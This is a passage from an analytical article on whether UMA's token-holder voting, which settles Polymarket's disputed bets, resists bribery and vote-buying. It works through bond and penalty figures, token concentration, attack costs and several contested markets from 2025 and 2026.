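Only the most unequal distribution protects the first round against an attack that would gain $6 million. Including the 400,000 people with one token each raises the index from 0 to 0.96 without changing the cost of an attack.

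The index is just as uninformative about majority votes. Six of the seven DAOs that Fábrega and colleagues list have a Gini index between 0.97 and 0.999. Their Nakamoto coefficients, the smallest number of accounts that together control a majority, range from 6 to 28. Uniswap has the highest Gini index of the seven but a coefficient of 28, while Decentraland, a virtual world, has a lower index and a coefficient of 6. The Nakamoto coefficient is closer to what a briber needs to know, but it counts accounts instead of people. It also doesn't measure what those people would lose by lying, or how likely each is to be pivotal.

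## Running the test on a live oracle: UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket has sent its disputed questions to UMA since 2022, and most of the record is public. UMA's written rules set some inputs to the test, such as the bond and the penalty for a wrong vote, but others, especially the token's price, change from day to day. Polymarket settles its short-term bets on price movements with Chainlink feeds rather than UMA.

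### How UMA settles a disputed question

Polymarket's *Resolution* and UMA's *FAQs* describe a procedure with up to six steps.

1. When Polymarket creates a market, it sends UMA a request containing the market's rules.
2. Once the outcome seems clear, an approved proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the proposer gets the bond back and a reward, which Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2.
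3. Anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount, usually within two hours. UMA allows as little as 15 minutes for a simple sports result. Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, can keep the window open longer for answers that its automated review flags.
4. The first dispute leads to a second proposal instead of a vote, so that one careless proposer or disputer can't hold up the market.
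5. If somebody disputes the second proposal too, people submit evidence on Discord for a day or two. Stakers then vote in secret and reveal their votes, which takes two days.
6. An outcome wins if at least 5 million UMA tokens take part and 65 per cent of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round.

The winner of the dispute gets back their own bond plus $375, which is half of the loser's bond. Stakers who vote against the result or miss the vote lose 0.1 per cent of their stake.

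These amounts give proposers a reason to be careful. A proposer who risks $750 to earn $2 loses money on average if more than one proposal in 376 is wrong. A disputer with no bet on the market risks $750 to earn $375, so if the question goes to a vote, disputing is profitable on average only when the chance of a correct result is above two-thirds.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's history from the blockchain and counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 per cent.

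### What has changed since 2025

Anyone used to be able to propose an answer. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported in August 2025 that UMA had passed a change restricting proposals to an approved list. Polymarket's page still says anyone can propose one. Nechepurenko points out that the contract can switch the restriction on or off for each request, so today's list doesn't prove who could propose an answer in the past.

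The list makes it harder to slip a false answer past inattentive bettors, because the attacker needs an approved proposer, but it doesn't protect the vote. An attacker who expects to win a vote can wait for a true proposal, dispute it, and then dispute its replacement. That sends the question to the token holders for $1,500 in bonds, which the attacker gets back by winning.

The two-dispute route was still in use in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on whether bitcoin would move from wallets attributed to its inventor. Traders had challenged two Yes proposals, and the question was in final review on 6 December.

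Polymarket has also taken on more of the decision itself. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy* (2025) describes the platform issuing more rule clarifications after several damaging disputes, while UMA's influence declined. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators. About 83 per cent of those that could be matched to a request came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification at that stage can prevent a dispute, but it also gives an attacker a reason to bribe whoever writes it.

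### UMA's own criterion

UMA's documentation has its own version of the test. UMA aims to keep the "cost of corruption", which corresponds to the attack cost, above the "profit from corruption", which corresponds to the gross gain.

The cost of corruption is the price of 51 per cent of the tokens that take part in votes. Each contract registered with UMA calculates the most an attacker could gain by controlling its answers, and UMA adds up these amounts to get the profit from corruption. For the cost to exceed the profit, the participating tokens must be worth about twice that total. If the margin is small, UMA's token holders can raise fees, which Risk Labs uses to buy and destroy tokens. This should raise the price of the remaining tokens.

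That calculation assumes a 51 per cent majority. With the current 65 per cent threshold, the tokens need to be worth only about 1.54 times the possible gain, so in theory the same tokens protect 27 per cent more money than before.

The mechanism depends on people acting in time. Token holders compare the two sides by hand and vote on the fees. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) audited UMA's code and found that nothing in it enforced the token purchases, so holders had to trust Risk Labs to make them quickly and correctly. The firm also noted that UMA wasn't using the defence against parasitic contracts described in its whitepaper and didn't intend to.

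UMA acknowledges in its documentation that bribery could undercut the criterion. In its model, honest voters share a total reward r. If holders of a fraction h of the tokens vote honestly, they earn r/h per unit of stake, so a bribe above that amount is enough to buy a vote. Once half the voters have defected, this threshold is 2r. UMA proposes that token holders vote for a higher reward whenever somebody offers a bribe.

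This defence has two weaknesses. A bribery contract can promise slightly more than whatever the reward turns out to be, and UMA decides such changes through the same voting system the attacker is trying to corrupt. OpenZeppelin made the related point that the contract governing UMA may be unable to repair a fault in the oracle, because the contract itself depends on the oracle.

UMA relies more on the token's price to deter corruption. Stakers can't withdraw for a week, so anyone who helps to corrupt a vote will still hold their tokens when the price falls. UMA tells users that an attacker would have to acquire 65 per cent of all UMA tokens, but its rules count only staked tokens, so an attacker would need fewer.

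### The inputs

An undated analysis by Definalist counted 34,734,995 UMA in the two main voting contracts, worth $86.8 million at the $2.50 price it used. The token count and the price may have changed a great deal since then, so the calculations below use three prices.

Evidence on the concentration of voting power is better. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA votes and the thirteen largest more than 65 per cent, enough to pass any result. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that nine wallets cast about half of the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, described in Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), found that the ten largest wallets held more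 than half of the voting power in most disputes.

These counts agree closely, but they count wallets rather than people. One person may control several of the thirteen, which would make a conspiracy easier to organise. A wallet may also vote on behalf of a group of holders, who might notice or object if its operator lied.

The five largest wallets can together keep any market from settling, because the others hold only 54.4 per cent of the votes and a result needs 65. They couldn't impose a false answer without help from other voters.

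An attacker's gain is harder to estimate. An attack on every question at once could gain at most the $499.8 million of open interest that DeFi Rate reports. For single disputes, news reports usually give only trading volume. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that the oracle secured over $3.6 billion in open interest in the 2024 presidential election market, but that figure is roughly the market's trading volume.

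### What a false answer would cost

With 34.7 million tokens staked, 65 per cent is about 22.6 million. An attacker could buy these from existing stakers, buy other tokens and stake them, or bribe the stakers to lie.

| What the attacker pays for | UMA tokens | At $0.50 | At $1 | At $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the stake, bought from stakers | 22.6 million | $11.3 million | $22.6 million | $56.4 million |
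| 65% of the stake, using newly staked tokens | 64.5 million | $32.3 million | $64.5 million | $161 million |
| The 0.1% penalty on 65% of the stake | 22,578 | $11,300 | $22,600 | $56,400 |

The second row is higher because new tokens enlarge the total. If no one else leaves, the attacker needs 64.5 million of 99.2 million tokens to reach 65 per cent.

UMA's criterion fails for the platform as a whole at all three prices. UMA would have to trade above $22 for 22.6 million tokens to cost more than $499.8 million. The result is less clear for an attack on a single market. At $2.50, buying the tokens from stakers is profitable only if the coalition can collect more than $56.4 million, and few markets are likely to have that many losing shares for sale.

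The purchase price also overstates the attacker's loss, because the tokens can be sold again. If their price fell by a fifth after the false answer, an attacker who had paid $56.4 million would lose $11.3 million. An attacker who borrowed the tokens instead could shift that loss onto the lenders.

Bribery is far cheaper. The last row shows the cost of covering the penalty for holders of 65 per cent of the stake if each expects to end up on the losing side. They would also give up a share of the penalties paid by others, and covering that adds at most a little over half to the cost. A gain of $100,000 would cover both. If the attack succeeds, the liars are the majority and pay no penalty, so a bribe paid only on failure, as in P + ε, costs almost nothing.

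This result doesn't depend on the doubtful inputs. If the staked total and the price were both ten times Definalist's figures, covering the penalty would cost $5.6 million, or about 1 per cent of Polymarket's open interest.

Bribery might be expensive because a false answer could lower the token's price. If the price halved from $2.50 to $1.25, holders of 22.6 million tokens would lose about $28 million. If only the thirteen largest wallets voted for the false answer and they had barely enough votes, each would be pivotal and would want its full loss covered.

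The briber can avoid paying this by recruiting more voters than necessary. The largest wallet has at least 9 per cent of the votes, since the top five average 9.1 per cent. To make that wallet dispensable, the briber needs another 9 per cent from outside the group, about a quarter of everything the smaller holders own, which might be difficult to arrange in two days. The concentration of UMA tokens therefore gives some protection if the large holders are honest or fear for their tokens, and spreading the tokens widely would weaken that protection.

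### Whether silence is cheaper

UMA's disputers post their bond in a dollar-backed token, so anyone with $750 can object. The number of independent disputers therefore doesn't depend on how widely UMA tokens are spread, and the hypothetical oracle's ceiling doesn't apply.

The reward alone gives little protection. At $375 per person, deterring a gain of $6 million would take more than 16,000 disputers. But bettors on the true side would also want the attacker to cover their losses, and many of them are watching a busy market. Buying silence is plausible mainly in small markets that few people follow, and there the attacker must also find an approved proposer willing to submit the false answer.

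On a large market, the vote is therefore the cheapest route, and it's the route that bettors' disputes lead to.

### The disputed markets

The amounts in this table are trading volumes, not open interest.

| Market | Date of dispute | Volume | Result | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine agrees to a US mineral deal | March 2025 | $7 million | Yes | Whether a qualifying agreement existed |
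| Zelenskyy wears a suit | July 2025 | $237 million | No | What counts as a suit |
| Polymarket launches in the US | December 2025 | $59 million | Sent to a vote | Whether a limited release was a launch |
| Strategy sells bitcoin in May | June 2026 | $60 million | No | Whether the sale had to be public in May |
| Permanent US–Iran peace deal | June 2026 | $345 million | In dispute in mid-June | Whether an interim deal was permanent |

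The Ukraine market comes closest to a plainly false answer. Press reports at the time attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder, who cast around 5 million tokens from three accounts. That is far short of 65 per cent, so many others must have voted the same way. *SoK* suggests that, even without a bribe, voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder has visibly backed something else. UMA keeps votes secret until the reveal, but holders can announce their views on Discord beforehand.

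Polymarket acknowledged that the result didn't match what its users expected, but refused refunds because it didn't regard the case as a market failure. Nobody has shown that the large holder was bribed.

The suit market concerned an outfit worn by Ukraine's president that much of the press called a suit. According to Particle News' *Polymarket confirms No ruling on Zelenskyy suit wager and faces legal threats*, the market was first marked Yes, UMA's oracle overturned that on 1 July, and No became final a week later. Angry bettors blamed large token holders. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, defended the vote but promised to consider changes to the process. A voter who stood to profit from No and a sincere one who thought the jacket too informal would have voted the same way, so we can't tell them apart from the result.

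The Strategy dispute was about which date should decide the market. The company, formerly called MicroStrategy, holds bitcoin as its main asset. On 1 June it disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes how traders challenged two proposals to settle the market as No, arguing that the rules depended on when the sale happened, not when the public learned of it. Nobody doubted the sale itself, because versions of the market with later deadlines had already settled as Yes.

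Before the vote, Polymarket published a notice that confirmation from outside the market's timeframe didn't count. Shares in No were trading at 89 cents. Voters chose No, as the notice implied and traders expected, so the result can be explained without bribery. But Polymarket published the notice after the event, and effectively told voters which reading to adopt.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and several of its executives in New York on 3 July, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports. The Defiant's *Traders sue Polymarket CEO Coplan over Strategy market decision* lists claims including breach of contract and deceptive practices. The traders want the $1 per share that a Yes result would have paid. Polymarket hadn't publicly responded when the article appeared.

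The remaining two cases are also about wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) explains that the company had opened its American platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether it was "live". Dina reports that the Iran dispute over the word "permanent" arose from an agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

### Voters with bets

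Conflicts of interest are much better documented than bribes. The *Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts, according to Chepkova. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The true share may be higher, because voters can bet from accounts that have not been linked to them.

A voter who has bet on the outcome can profit from lying without a bribe. A holder with 500,000 staked tokens worth $2.50 each loses $1,250 by voting with the minority. If they also own shares that would pay $100,000 only after a false answer, lying is worthwhile as long as their vote raises the chance of that answer by more than 1.25 percentage points, ignoring any fall in the token's price. Someone with 1 or 2 per cent of the stake could easily believe that their vote does so.

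One such voter, known as Scout, lost his place in UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted regularly voting on markets in which he had bets, and defended the practice to the *Journal* by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". His argument has some merit, since people who have bet on a question have studied its rules, but the same knowledge helps them find a wording that favours their own position.

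Bettors can also influence the vote without owning any tokens. Polymarket Guide says UMA's voters treat a market's price as a sign of how it should resolve. If so, a trader who buys many No shares increases their bet and also makes No look more like the accepted answer. This is expensive if other traders sell No shares as the price rises, so it works best on an ambiguous question, where those traders have less reason to be confident.

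DL News reported allegations that groups of bettors coordinated to sway outcomes, including through multiple Discord accounts. Two traders named by its sources denied it, one calling it an "urban legend", and accused other groups of doing the same. Polymarket's terms prohibit manipulation without defining it, which makes such accusations difficult to settle.

No one has documented a payment to a voter in any of these disputes. This is weak evidence that bribery doesn't happen, because a private payment may leave no trace linking it to a vote. There is also no public sign of the bribery contracts that researchers have shown to be feasible.

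### Why nobody has attacked a large, clear question

If bribery is so cheap, the lack of an obvious theft needs explaining. The 2024 presidential election market was the largest political market in Polymarket's history, yet it settled without a dispute.

One reason is that an attacker might win the vote and still not get the money. Nechepurenko found that the contracts connecting Polymarket to UMA let administrators pause a question, flag it and, after a safety period, resolve it by hand, although The Defiant describes Polymarket as unable to override UMA's vote. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes a similar emergency power for groups of linked markets. Nechepurenko notes that such functions are evidence of what administrators can do but not of how often they have done it. An attacker who falsified the result of a presidential election would have to expect administrators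 to use these powers.

Polymarket has already disagreed with UMA in public. DL News reported that in June 2024 UMA's voters overwhelmingly decided that the evidence didn't show Barron Trump had been involved in launching a crypto token. Lambur said, "I believe that our voters did well and acted honestly." Polymarket rejected the decision, and Definalist reports that people who had bet on Yes received refunds. Refunds reimburse the victims without taking money back from the winners, so they deter an attacker less than a blocked payout would.

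These powers make bettors safer, but they also change what the test measures. If Polymarket would intervene after an obvious lie, the security of clear questions comes partly from its reputation and its control of the contracts. UMA's token holders then have the most influence over ambiguous questions, where an intervention would be as controversial as the vote.

Another reason is that it is hard to buy up the losing shares of a clear question without alerting the sellers. Ambiguous questions are more attractive because both sides still have large positions, a vote for either one is defensible, and a bettor with tokens can profit without persuading anyone to lie.

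Large holders might also refuse because, as UMA argues, they fear their tokens would lose value. The record only partly supports this. UMA expects its token to collapse after a corrupt result, and losing its main customer would be a likely cause. Yet Polymarket kept using UMA after the Ukraine and suit disputes, even though alternatives exist. Kalshi decides its own disputes, and in May 2026 the trading platform Hyperliquid launched markets that its validators settle from a pre-specified source using automated software.

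Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Disputes are increasing as the platform grows. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025. Voters who backed the disputed results have kept Polymarket as a customer, so they have less reason to expect a collapse next time. If customers left, the token's price would fall, making a majority cheaper to buy, which *SoK* warns could lead to a spiral of further attacks.
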